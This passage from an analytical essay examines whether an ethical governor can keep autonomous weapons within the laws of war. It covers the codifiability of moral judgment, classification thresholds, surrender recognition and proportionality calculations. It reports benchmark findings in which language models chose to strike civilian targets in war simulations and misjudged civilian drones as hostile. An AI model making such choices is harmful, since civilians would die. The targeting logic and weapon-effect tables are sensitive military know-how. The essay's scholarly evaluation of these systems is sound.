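Aristotle gives an early version of the objection in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, he says, but on some matters no general rule is always correct. A lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes be wrong. When it is, a judge should correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone.

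H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, described a different difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Someone has to make that choice when such a case arises. Hart also insisted that rules settle most ordinary cases, so his argument is no reason to give up on writing them.

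The two difficulties would affect a governor differently. If it is unclear whether a tent with two nurses is a hospital, an engineer who thinks of the question can choose an answer in advance. Aristotle's difficulty arises even when the words are clear. The field is plainly not a cultural landmark, so the interpreter has nothing to flag as doubtful, and the governor permits the attack.

John McDowell went further in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". He argued that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows about how to live. He writes that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part", in a passage reprinted in the philosophy blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). However carefully someone drew up a code, he thought, applying it mechanically would strike people as wrong in some cases. On this view, the ability to see that a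 rule gives the wrong result cannot be another rule in the code.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove, and they say that, if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity". With the background principle from just war theory (the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight) that combatants should be moral agents, the argument runs:

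1. A robot can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment as a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgment in this way.
3. So a robot cannot exercise moral judgment.
4. Those who decide to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgment.
5. So there is a serious moral reason against leaving those decisions to robots.

Purves and colleagues focus mostly on the second premise. Besides McDowell, they cite Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral judgment responds to the details of each case and does not apply general principles. They also point out that philosophers who do believe in general principles, including John Stuart Mill, accept that rules of conduct need exceptions and that people need judgment to apply them. These arguments make the second premise plausible but fall far short of proving it.

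The argument against autonomous weapons in general depends mostly on the first premise, which the blogger notes Purves and colleagues hardly defend. A machine that learned from examples might not need a complete list of principles. Arkin's governor works from a written list, so the first premise fits it fairly well. When the argument is applied to the governor, the doubtful step is the fourth, because Arkin claimed that the governor could block unlawful shots, not that it exercises moral judgment. Purves and colleagues would need to show that blocking unlawful shots takes moral judgment too.

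*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes another argument of principle, applying mathematical logic and computer science to variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram to kill fewer people. The best-known limit in computer science is that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Limits of this kind don't affect the prototype's propositional logic, because a computer can always work out whether a finite combination of true-or-false statements is true.

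### Whether the reasons matter

Critics of the argument ask why judgment should matter if the machine gets better results. In the blog post's example, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a robot with no moral judgment picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. Most people would probably prefer the robot, at least if the wrong targets were equally bad. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer factual mistakes and fewer mistakes in carrying out decisions.

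They reply that a combatant should also act for the right reasons. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules on civilians and proportionality but gives no weight to the suffering he causes. They argue that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should also be uneasy about sending a robot. They think this objection always counts against using a robot, but that a large enough reduction in other mistakes could outweigh it.

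In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) answers that driverless cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, yet few people want to ban them for lacking the right reasons. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, doubts that soldiers usually act for the right reasons either, since they have handed the decision to go to war to someone else. Purves and Jenkins, two of the original three authors, later acknowledged with Skerker, in the summary of *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have "had difficulty explaining" why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. In the continuing dispute about what humans contribute, Kevin Jon Heller criticised arguments based on "the human" in 2023, and Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*.

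The sociopath example doesn't help decide whether people can write the rules, though it may show something about killing. If Purves and colleagues are right about reasons, their objection would apply even to a governor whose rules were perfect.

In a more relevant criticism, Arandjelović argues that people cannot codify moral judgment because individuals are inconsistent and disagree, and that the objection therefore sets a higher standard for machines than for humans. This is partly fair, since two good officers might disagree about the funeral in the field. But disagreement doesn't explain Aristotle's cases, in which nearly everyone can see that a rule has given the wrong result. Disagreement about what the rule should be also makes the programmer's job harder.

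### How much of virtue the law requires

McDowell was writing about a whole moral outlook, whereas the laws of war cover much less. Their drafters wrote them for armies full of young, frightened soldiers, most of whom had never studied moral philosophy. Neither a soldier nor a machine needs practical wisdom to obey the ban on poison. If the governor only has to keep the robot within the law, the claim that nobody can codify virtue may be true but have little bearing on the governor.

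This reply works for the concrete rules. It is much weaker for rules that use words such as "reasonable", "harmful" or "excessive", because drafters often chose such words when they could not list the cases in advance. Schieman, for example, tells his son not to hit people, but really means that his son should never hit anyone who is not physically harming him. When he tries to state the full rule, he ends up with "don't hit others unless it is strictly necessary", which is vague again. The drafters of Article 19 had the same problem with hospitals.

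Dombrovszki's comparison with traffic gives some reason for optimism about vague rules. A driverless car has to obey a police officer whose hand signals contradict the lights, allow for drivers who break the rules, and perhaps judge when going 10 percent over the speed limit is acceptable. Nobody has written all of this down, yet driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dombrovszki acknowledges that war is harder in at least one respect, because camouflage and deception are common on a battlefield. Drivers rarely disguise their vehicles. A driverless car can also usually slow down and try again when it is unsure, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

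### MacIntosh's defence of automated law

*Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) argues that the ideal of the rule of law requires people to automate the law as far as they can, because law is supposed to apply impartially and the humans who apply it are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can work without time pressure while colleagues and outside groups check for mistakes, and the machine can then apply the result under pressure. MacIntosh thinks perception is the hard part, so a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier. He imagines a "WebGeneral", a program that authorizes or refuses a mission after platoon leaders answer questions about the importance of the target and the risks to soldiers and civilians.

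MacIntosh recognises that whether a program can check the law of war depends on what law is. He distinguishes what he calls the rote conception, in which law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally, from the deliberation conception, in which it consists of continuing argument about ambiguous rules and how they apply. The rote conception suits a governor much better, but MacIntosh thinks people greatly overestimate the difficulty of building a machine that could operate under either.

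MacIntosh gives the example of a machine that sentences offenders. A human interviewer rates the offender's remorse from 1 to 10, and the machine gives lighter sentences for higher scores. People might find the results acceptable even though the method sounds crude, because the law leaves judges so much latitude. "Good enough is all that law ever is," he writes. The example also supports his opponents, because the interviewer makes the difficult judgment and the machine only applies a formula to the resulting score. In Arkin's system, a person likewise reduces a difficult judgment to a number when assigning a military necessity level.

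MacIntosh also imagines a machine that chooses at random among the interpretations that the parties in a court case propose. It looks for earlier decisions that support its choice, and if it finds none, it tries another interpretation. If several interpretations are legally defensible, he argues, any of them will do. This is a strong answer to Hart. Somebody has to decide the unclear cases anyway, and a team of lawyers may well decide better than a lieutenant under fire. If one lawyer thinks a hospital needs two hours' warning and another thinks it needs six, the programmer doesn't have to work out which is the one correct answer.

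Unlike a judge, who must decide for one side, a governor can refuse to fire. The team can therefore pick six hours and accept that the robot will not fire on some lawful targets. This is better than choosing at random when a bad choice could kill a ward full of patients.

MacIntosh argues less successfully against Aristotle and concedes part of the point. He writes that knowing what law is includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law will always specify when. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore not fully understand law. For a governor, this matters mainly when an attack is lawful but wrong, as it might be in the field. To spare the mourners, the robot would need to recognise a reason for restraint that its rules do not contain. It would not need to break the law, because an attacker is normally free to hold fire.

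MacIntosh's final standard for autonomous machines is also much higher than Arkin's. He says a machine should be free to choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where people expect it to work. It should be able to justify its choices, respond to objections and learn from its mistakes. Arkin's governor can report which constraint blocked a shot, but it can't consider an argument that the constraint was wrong. MacIntosh's paper is therefore a better defence of automating law in general than of Arkin's governor.

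### Learning from cases

Children learn to be good through examples, correction and practice rather than by memorising a complete moral code, and many grow into adults who can recognise an exception they could not have stated beforehand. Even if McDowell is right that their knowledge cannot be written as rules, human brains still acquire it. Arandjelović adds that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Unless something about brains is impossible to reproduce, a machine might acquire the same ability without anyone writing the rules down.

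*Should we stop killer robots* replies to the first premise of Purves and colleagues' argument by arguing that programmers can tell a machine how to find patterns in a large set of cases without telling it which moral principles to follow. MacIntosh similarly suggests exposing a robot to people's "unsystematised moral reflexes" and letting it copy them. Purves and colleagues could answer, as some philosophers do, that moral judgment requires consciousness or practical wisdom that no computer could have. But those claims need their own defence, because the difficulty of writing rules doesn't establish them.

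Schieman says he is somewhat sympathetic to learned compliance, because a machine that complied with the law without representing it might still leave everyone in a war better off. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians rather than the ban itself. It might learn never to target them, or never to target them unless something unusual was at stake. The two rules could produce the same behavior in training but differ in a case that matters, and engineers might not be able to tell which one the machine had learned.

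He also argued that learning systems struggled outside the tasks and data they were trained on. This objection has weakened, because he was writing when ChatGPT was new and general-purpose models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The worry about hidden exceptions has weakened less, because a model can perform well on new cases without anyone knowing what rule, if any, explains its success.

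A design team could try to combine the two approaches by having a learned model analyze video of a hospital and post the statement `HospitalUsedForHarmfulActs` for a written constraint to use. The operator could still read the constraint, but the model's reasoning behind the statement would be much harder to inspect. To train the model, people would also have to collect a large number of real or simulated hospital cases and label each use of the building as harmful or not. The labellers would be interpreting Article 19, probably with many disagreements, before the robot flew.

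### Rules that are stricter than the law

A governor doesn't need an exact code of the laws of war. Holding fire always satisfies Arkin's formal aim, so the rules can be far too strict and still meet it. If McDowell's argument succeeds, no code could pick out exactly the set of ethical lethal responses, but people might still be able to describe a part of that set large enough to be useful.

The philosopher Susanne Burri makes this reply in a 2018 paper that Arandjelović quotes. She argues that an autonomous weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for a permissible attack. Arandjelović agrees that her argument shows the weapons are sometimes permissible, but he considers it needlessly limiting. Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that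 the case for autonomous targeting in specific restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

The laws of war seldom require anyone to kill, which makes strict rules easier to accept. A robot that refuses to shoot a lawful target has usually broken no law. Its refusal can still lead to deaths if it was supposed to protect a convoy or a village, and commanders would probably stop using a weapon that often failed this way.

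Making a rule stricter also helps only if it restricts the right things. A ban on firing within 500 metres of any building would protect hospitals, museums and most homes without anyone having to define a hospital, but it would not protect the funeral in the field, however much the programmer increased the distance. Someone would have to anticipate funerals or ban attacks on any group of people not visibly fighting, which would rule out many lawful attacks.

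Even conditions that seem sufficient can have exceptions. A rule might permit fire on an enemy tank in a desert when no building or civilian vehicle is within five kilometres. But the crew may have climbed out to surrender, or a herder may have taken shelter in the tank's shadow. The programmer can make the rule more reliable by adding checks for both, but McDowell would expect another exception eventually. A team could therefore hope to make wrongful shots rare, but it could not prove from the rules alone that it had excluded them all.

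Arandjelović separates a strong claim, that no set of rules could capture moral decision-making, from a weaker one, that the rules would be too complex to be practicable. The strong claim does little to undermine a governor that can refuse to fire. The weaker claim is more serious for Arkin, and its force depends on where the robot is used. A short list of conditions might be good enough for tanks in an empty desert, provided a commander had judged correctly that the desert was empty. The list would have to be very long, or so strict that the robot hardly ever fired, if the robot were sent over a village with a clinic, a shrine and a burial that afternoon.

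## Deciding whether a person or object may be attacked

The governor's first check compares $\lambda$, the certainty of the target's classification, with $\tau$, the threshold that people set before the mission. If $\lambda$ is lower, the robot holds fire.

A computer can compare two numbers instantly, but it is much harder to get either number right.

### The same reading in two places

Suppose a drone's sensor flags 95 percent of the combatants it sees and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It is tempting to conclude that anyone it flags is 95 percent likely to be a combatant. But that also depends on how many of the people present are combatants, because a large civilian population produces many false flags even at a low error rate. The table shows what happens if the drone looks at 10,000 people in each of three places:

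| Combatants among those present | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

If $b$ is the share of combatants among those present, the certainty for a flagged person is

$$\lambda = \frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}$$

With the certainty threshold $\tau$ at 0.90, the same sensor reading leads the governor to block the shot where 10 percent of the people present are combatants and to allow it where 50 percent are. The certainty reaches 0.90 when about 32 percent are combatants.

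A governor ought to be more cautious among civilians, so this result counts in favour of the threshold. But the threshold works only if the perception system uses the right value of $b$. Image classifiers' scores often reflect the mix of examples in their training data. If developers trained this classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, it might give a score of 0.95 everywhere, including in a town where the correct score was 0.68. The governor would then allow the shots, and about a third of the people the robot attacked there would be civilians. The governor could not detect the mistake, because it receives only the score.

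Someone has to estimate who is in the area. Suppose an army orders a town to evacuate, and its planners assume that half of the people still there are fighters. If many families have stayed because they have no car, the true share may be a tenth. Even if the sensor works as the manufacturer promised, the certainties calculated from the planners' assumption would be wrong.

### What a threshold commits people to

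The threshold depends on how people compare two mistakes. Let $H$ be the harm of killing a civilian and $B$ the harm of sparing a combatant, who may go on to kill someone. If the robot fires, it kills a civilian with probability $1-\lambda$, so the expected harm is $(1-\lambda)H$. If it holds fire, it spares a combatant with probability $\lambda$, so the expected harm is $\lambda B$. Firing does less expected harm only if

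$$\lambda B > (1-\lambda)H, \quad \text{which means} \quad \lambda > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The threshold should therefore be $\tau = H/(H+B)$. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a combatant, $\tau$ is 0.90, and if it is 99 times as bad, $\tau$ is 0.99. Anyone who sets $\tau$ to 0.90 has in effect chosen a ratio of nine, even if they didn't think about it that way.

No sensor can measure this ratio, because it is a moral choice. The choice makes a large practical difference. At a threshold of 0.99, the robot in the example could not fire on a single flag even if half the people were combatants. If a tenth were combatants, a flag would meet that threshold only if the sensor wrongly flagged no more than about one civilian in 940, compared with one in 20 in the example.

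The prototype uses one threshold for each class throughout a mission, but $B$ varies between combatants. Sparing a man who is aiming a rocket launcher at an ambulance is much worse than sparing a sleeping army cook. A designer could let the threshold vary with the threat, but someone would then have to choose a value of $B$ for each kind of threat.

Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think civilians have a right not to be attacked that no military benefit can outweigh. Setting $H$ to infinity would not express this view well. The threshold would be 1, and since sensors can never identify a target with complete certainty, the robot would never fire.

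### Civilians and doubt

Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol defines civilians by exclusion. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's reading of the law. In a war between states, a civilian is anyone who is neither a member of the armed forces nor part of a levée en masse, a spontaneous uprising by inhabitants against an invading army. In a civil war, members of organised armed groups are also not civilians if their continuous function is to fight.

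Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, argues in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that a programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but that the laws of war give no specification of a civilian that a machine could use. They define a civilian as someone who is not a member of the armed forces. This is difficult to code because membership is a relationship between a person and an organisation, while a camera records only how the person looks and moves. The negative wording is not really the difficulty, since a program can handle "not a member" as easily as "a member".

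Uniforms show who belongs to a fighting force. Sharkey accepts that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, the problem of deciding who may be attacked might be little worse for robots than it is for ordinary bombing. This supports Arkin's later advice to keep lethal robots out of counter-insurgencies.

Article 50 also says that in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". The governor matches the structure of this rule by holding fire unless the evidence reaches the threshold. But the article does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. At a certainty of 0.90, one in ten of the people attacked would be a civilian, and many people would call that doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained. Two states could therefore both claim to follow the rule while using very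 different values of $\tau$.

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A school bus can meet this test when it is carrying troops to the front but not when it is full of children, and a classifier that recognises buses would label it the same way in both cases.

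### Civilians who take part in the fighting

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols don't define direct participation. Melzer recommends three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack.
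- It causes that harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation.
- Its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A drone's infrared image of a woman digging beside a road at night could look the same in three different cases. If she is burying a bomb to hit an army convoy, she meets all three conditions. If she is repairing a water pipe, she meets none. If the bomb is meant for a neighbour in a family feud, the harm is serious and direct, but she is not supporting either side in the war, so she is a criminal and not a participant in hostilities.

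Whether a person may be attacked also depends on timing. Under the guidance, preparing the attack, travelling to it and returning from it count as part of the act. The woman with the convoy bomb could be attacked on her way home, but not while hanging out laundry the next morning. If she belonged to an armed group and her continuous function was to fight, she could be attacked then too. Even a perfect description of what she was doing that morning would therefore not establish whether she was a lawful target. The robot would also need a history of her conduct and any ties to an armed group, which would usually have to come from human intelligence officers.

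The guidance is not binding, and Melzer says it does not necessarily reflect even a majority view of the experts the Red Cross consulted. The United States has not accepted significant parts of it. A programmer who coded the three conditions would therefore be taking one side in a legal dispute.

Keeping robots out of counter-insurgencies would not completely remove the problem of telling which civilians are directly participating in hostilities. In Ukraine, civilians have used a phone app to report incoming missiles and drones to the air defences. From above, they look like anyone else using a phone, and lawyers disagree about whether such reporting is direct participation.

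### Surrender and wounds

A person can also gain protection during a fight. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that even a robot that could identify soldiers well might fail to recognise their surrender. He suggests that software might identify a soldier by finding a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work fairly well in a trench. But a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet and raised his hands would still match, because the rifle is within half a metre of him. Sharkey imagines armed men forcing children to carry empty rifles, and those children would match too.

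The signs of surrender also vary. According to Sparrow, tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Software might learn to recognise these signals. Surrendering infantry are harder to recognise because their gestures differ between places and units, and some may be pretending. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, a war crime. An enemy could easily exploit a robot that stopped whenever someone raised their hands, so Sparrow concludes that the robot would need to judge whether the person really intended to surrender.

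The prototype's algorithm leaves this judgment to perception. It checks for surrender only after a prohibition has blocked the shot, so surrender can stop an attack only if someone has written a prohibition that covers it and the perception system has reported the surrender. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), another list of rules for autonomous weapons, also assumes that surrender will be recognised. Its "target-surrendered" switch keeps the weapon tracking a person who has complied with a demand to surrender but stops it from attacking. Asking for a particular action, such as lying face down, would make surrender easier to recognise, but would not help a soldier who had been deafened by an explosion or did not speak the language.

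Electronic beacons could also be used to signal surrender to robots. Sparrow thinks they could work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but finds it implausible that every militia would carry them. Soldiers who had lost their beacons could not surrender to a robot unless it still recognised the ordinary signals.

Wounded people have no standard signal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people wear no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise from optical or infrared images that someone was wounded, surrendering or unarmed. This is difficult because, for example, an unconscious man and a sniper may both lie still in the grass for an hour.

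People disagree about how well a robot must do this. Sparrow describes three standards: the actual performance of soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Arkin compares robots with the actual performance of soldiers, which is the lowest standard. That makes sense if the aim is only to reduce the number of wrongful deaths. People who think a surrendered soldier has a right to his enemy's care would want at least the second standard, whether a human or a robot holds the weapon.

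### Sharkey's three missing components

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that robots lacked three of the main things needed to comply with the principle of distinction. Their sensors and vision software could perhaps detect a human but could not distinguish civilians from combatants or recognise the wounded. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code. Even with good sensors, robots would lack battlefield awareness, the common-sense understanding of a situation that soldiers use to interpret what they see.

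Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* gives an example of battlefield awareness. David Sullivan, an Air Force pilot, had ordered a drone crew to begin the ten-minute sequence for a missile strike on a group of men when he noticed two of them doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and knew that they did not exercise like that. Further checks showed that the men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike. Software could learn to label a push-up in clear video, but Sullivan also had to realise, without being told to look for exercise, that the push-ups were evidence of which army the men belonged to.

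Sharkey thought that limited discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable. He called the governor a "back-end system" because it relied on perception that other people had yet to develop. Arkin's team openly assumed that others would develop it, so he and they mainly disagreed about whether it would ever exist.

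### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Machines now recognise military objects much better than Sharkey expected. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the range of target recognition in Ukraine had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The software can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry, and its developers also designed it to spot decoys. But these findings don't show how often the software mistakes a farmer for an infantryman, or whether it can tell that an infantryman has given up. The Decoder also relays President Zelenskyy's account of Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots. This account is weak evidence that machines can recognise surrender, because people operated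 the ground robots by remote control in a comparable attack in 2024.

Russia appears to have gone further in removing the operator. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian drone with computer vision that is configured to select and attack targets after launch. Some of the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that an operator would need.

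A strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 shows that recognising an object settles little about whether it may be attacked. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station and let its software choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks of the kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, hit the wall of an apartment building, where the explosion killed three people sheltering nearby.

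The deaths came from a failed approach, so they don't show that the software confused civilians with soldiers. But if the drone had hit a propane tank, it would have recognised its target correctly and the attack could still have been unlawful. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it meets the test in Article 52, and local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects in these trials. A perception system could report "propane tank" with a certainty of 0.999 without establishing whether anyone may attack the tank. The software Hindustan Times describes is a narrow classifier, which recognises a single class of object. A Ukrainian pilot told Telegraph India's *No way without AI* that his guidance system had learned categories such as motorcycles and cars, which are also kinds of object rather than legal categories.

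General-purpose models can consider more of the context, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that accept images directed defending drones against incoming ones. Each mistook a civilian drone for a hostile one at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged one drone hostile partly because it had propeller guards, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called the same drone harmless. These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. The models also didn't have to judge anything as subtle as a person's intentions.

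Other tests examine only the decision and leave out perception. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave language models 136 military scenarios and scored their compliance with the laws of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for modest onboard computers, scored 31.0 percent. Indiscriminate targeting of civilians made up 19 percent of all violations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted how often models chose to strike purely civilian targets in a 14-turn simulation. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes, GPT-4o averaged 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

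The best result in *WARBENCH* is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines have no common-sense understanding of a battlefield. The gap between the two models also matters, because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the model it carries. A model that reasons well about a written scenario may still fail on video. *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (2025) reports that vision-language models still struggle with complex drone images, which often contain crowded targets, large differences in scale and cluttered backgrounds.

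*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more optimistic. It describes recognizing protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people out of the fight as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its demonstration is at the easy end of that range, with a standard algorithm finding the red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This capability would be worth having on any armed drone, but most of the people a drone must spare are not marked with a red cross.

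Sensing has improved the most of Sharkey's three components, at least for objects. Learned models have weakened his point about definitions, since a programmer no longer has to write one. People still have to label the training examples as civilian or combatant, though. Battlefield awareness is the hardest to assess, because these studies test either recognition or judgment and rarely both. None of them measures how often a machine mistakes civilians for fighters in real combat footage, and without that error rate nobody can calculate a trustworthy $\lambda$ for a person.

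### Waiting for more evidence

Arkin and colleagues suggested that a robot could use tactics to raise its certainty before deciding whether to attack. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the people are combatants, one flag from the sensor gives a certainty of 68 percent that the person is a combatant. If the drone looks again and the sensor flags the same person a second time, the certainty rises to about 98 percent, provided the errors in the two looks are independent.

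Successive frames from the same sensor are often not independent evidence. If the sensor flagged a farmer because his shovel looks like a rifle, it will probably flag him again in the next frame. Ten such frames may provide little more evidence than one, and software that treated them as independent would wrongly calculate that he is almost certainly armed. Looking from another angle or with another kind of sensor would help more.

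Waiting is most useful when the missing evidence is about conduct. A few more minutes of watching might show the woman by the road lifting a length of pipe out of the ground, but would reveal much less about whether a man ploughing a field belongs to an armed group. If the convoy is close, people may die during the wait, and a small attack drone with a low battery can't wait for long.

### A radar on a school roof

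Some targets are much easier to judge than people. Sparrow says that submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations have features that make them comparatively easy to recognise. Air combat also has no widely agreed way to surrender. A governor for weapons that attack only such targets could avoid most questions about civilians who take part in fighting and soldiers who have stopped.

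Sharkey tests this reply with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. It compares the signal with a database and, if the radar is not friendly, dives into it. Sharkey points out that the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

His example shows that an easily recognised target does not make the whole decision easy, because a certainty of 0.99 that the signal comes from an enemy radar gives no information about the building underneath it. It does not show that the Harpy has misidentified its target. An enemy air defence radar is normally a military objective wherever it stands, so most lawyers would treat the danger to the children as a matter of precautions and proportionality. A governor would have an advantage over the Harpy here, because it could check the radar's position against a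 list of schools.

The BLU-108, a US submunition, has the same limitation. It releases four warheads that look for hot objects with a suitable profile, such as vehicles. This works well against a column of tanks, but Sharkey notes that the warheads would destroy buses and cars if released over a town. The person who decides where to drop it distinguishes military targets from civilian ones, and that judgment holds because the warheads can reach only about 820 feet in any direction. A robot that can travel for hours may leave the area its commander had in mind, unless the mission orders confine it.

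A submarine in the open ocean is an easy target for a robot because it is distinctive, and there is usually nothing nearby that the robot could mistake for it and nobody it could kill along with it. A robot can also recognize a radar by its signal, but a radar beside a school emits the same signal whether the classrooms are full or empty, so the robot can't use the signal to tell whether an attack would endanger children.

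## Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage

Suppose the drone's maps do show the school beneath the radar, and its camera confirms that the children are in class. Whether anyone may attack the radar depends on how many children the attack is likely to kill and what the attacker would gain. Arkin's governor makes this comparison last, after finding that no prohibition applies and that an order requires the shot.

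### Two separate duties

Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers disagree about which harms and which advantages count. An expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent its first session on which advantages count and part of its second on whether the safety of the attacker's own troops is one of them. The London research institute Chatham House (2018) consulted military and government lawyers, humanitarian organisations and academics because fighting in cities had raised questions about which harms an attacker must consider. Henderson, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, discusses whether to include "reverberating effects", which appear only in the long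 term. For example, if a bomb cuts a power line, patients may die weeks later in a hospital that the blast did not damage.

Article 57 adds a duty to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. An attack can satisfy Article 51 and still break Article 57. If a bomb destroys an army headquarters and kills one passer-by, few lawyers would call the harm excessive. But if the pilot had a smaller bomb that would have worked as well and killed nobody, she should have used it.

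### How the prototype searches for a weapon

In the prototype, a module called the collateral damage estimator handles both duties. It uses a table of weapon effects, which Arkin's team labelled hypothetical. These are the entries for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
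|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The bomb is 4.5 times as likely to destroy the convoy as the missile, but it endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large.

The procedure receives the target, its military necessity level and the setting, and then works as follows:

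1. It selects the most effective weapon.
2. It sets the lowest harm found so far, a variable called `MinimumCarnage`, to infinity, so that the first acceptable position will replace it.
3. It goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. The release position determines where the weapon lands.
4. At each position, it checks the prohibitions again. If the blast would damage a hospital, it discards the position.
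5. For each remaining position, it calculates the "carnage" and stores the position if the figure is the lowest so far.
6. After the last position, it checks whether the carnage is too high for the target's necessity level. If not, it returns the weapon and position, and the robot attacks.
7. If the carnage is too high, or if every position breaks a prohibition, it moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. When it runs out of weapons, it reports failure and the robot holds fire.

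Step 6 of the listing contains a small error, because it tests the carnage at the last position calculated instead of the lowest carnage found. If followed literally, the program could reject a weapon that had a safe position, but it could not accept one whose best position was too harmful.

The definition of carnage leaves a larger gap. The estimator combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy combatants and friendly troops, but Arkin's team did not publish the weights. Someone has to decide how many ruined shops are as bad as one death. Including enemy casualties is also odd, because the law's proportionality test does not count them as harm. If they had much weight, the program might select a position that killed fewer soldiers and more civilians.

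Step 6 relies on a second hypothetical table, which sets a limit on collateral damage for each level of military necessity:

| Military necessity | Worst collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

With the damage categories numbered from 0 (none) to 3 (high), the test is

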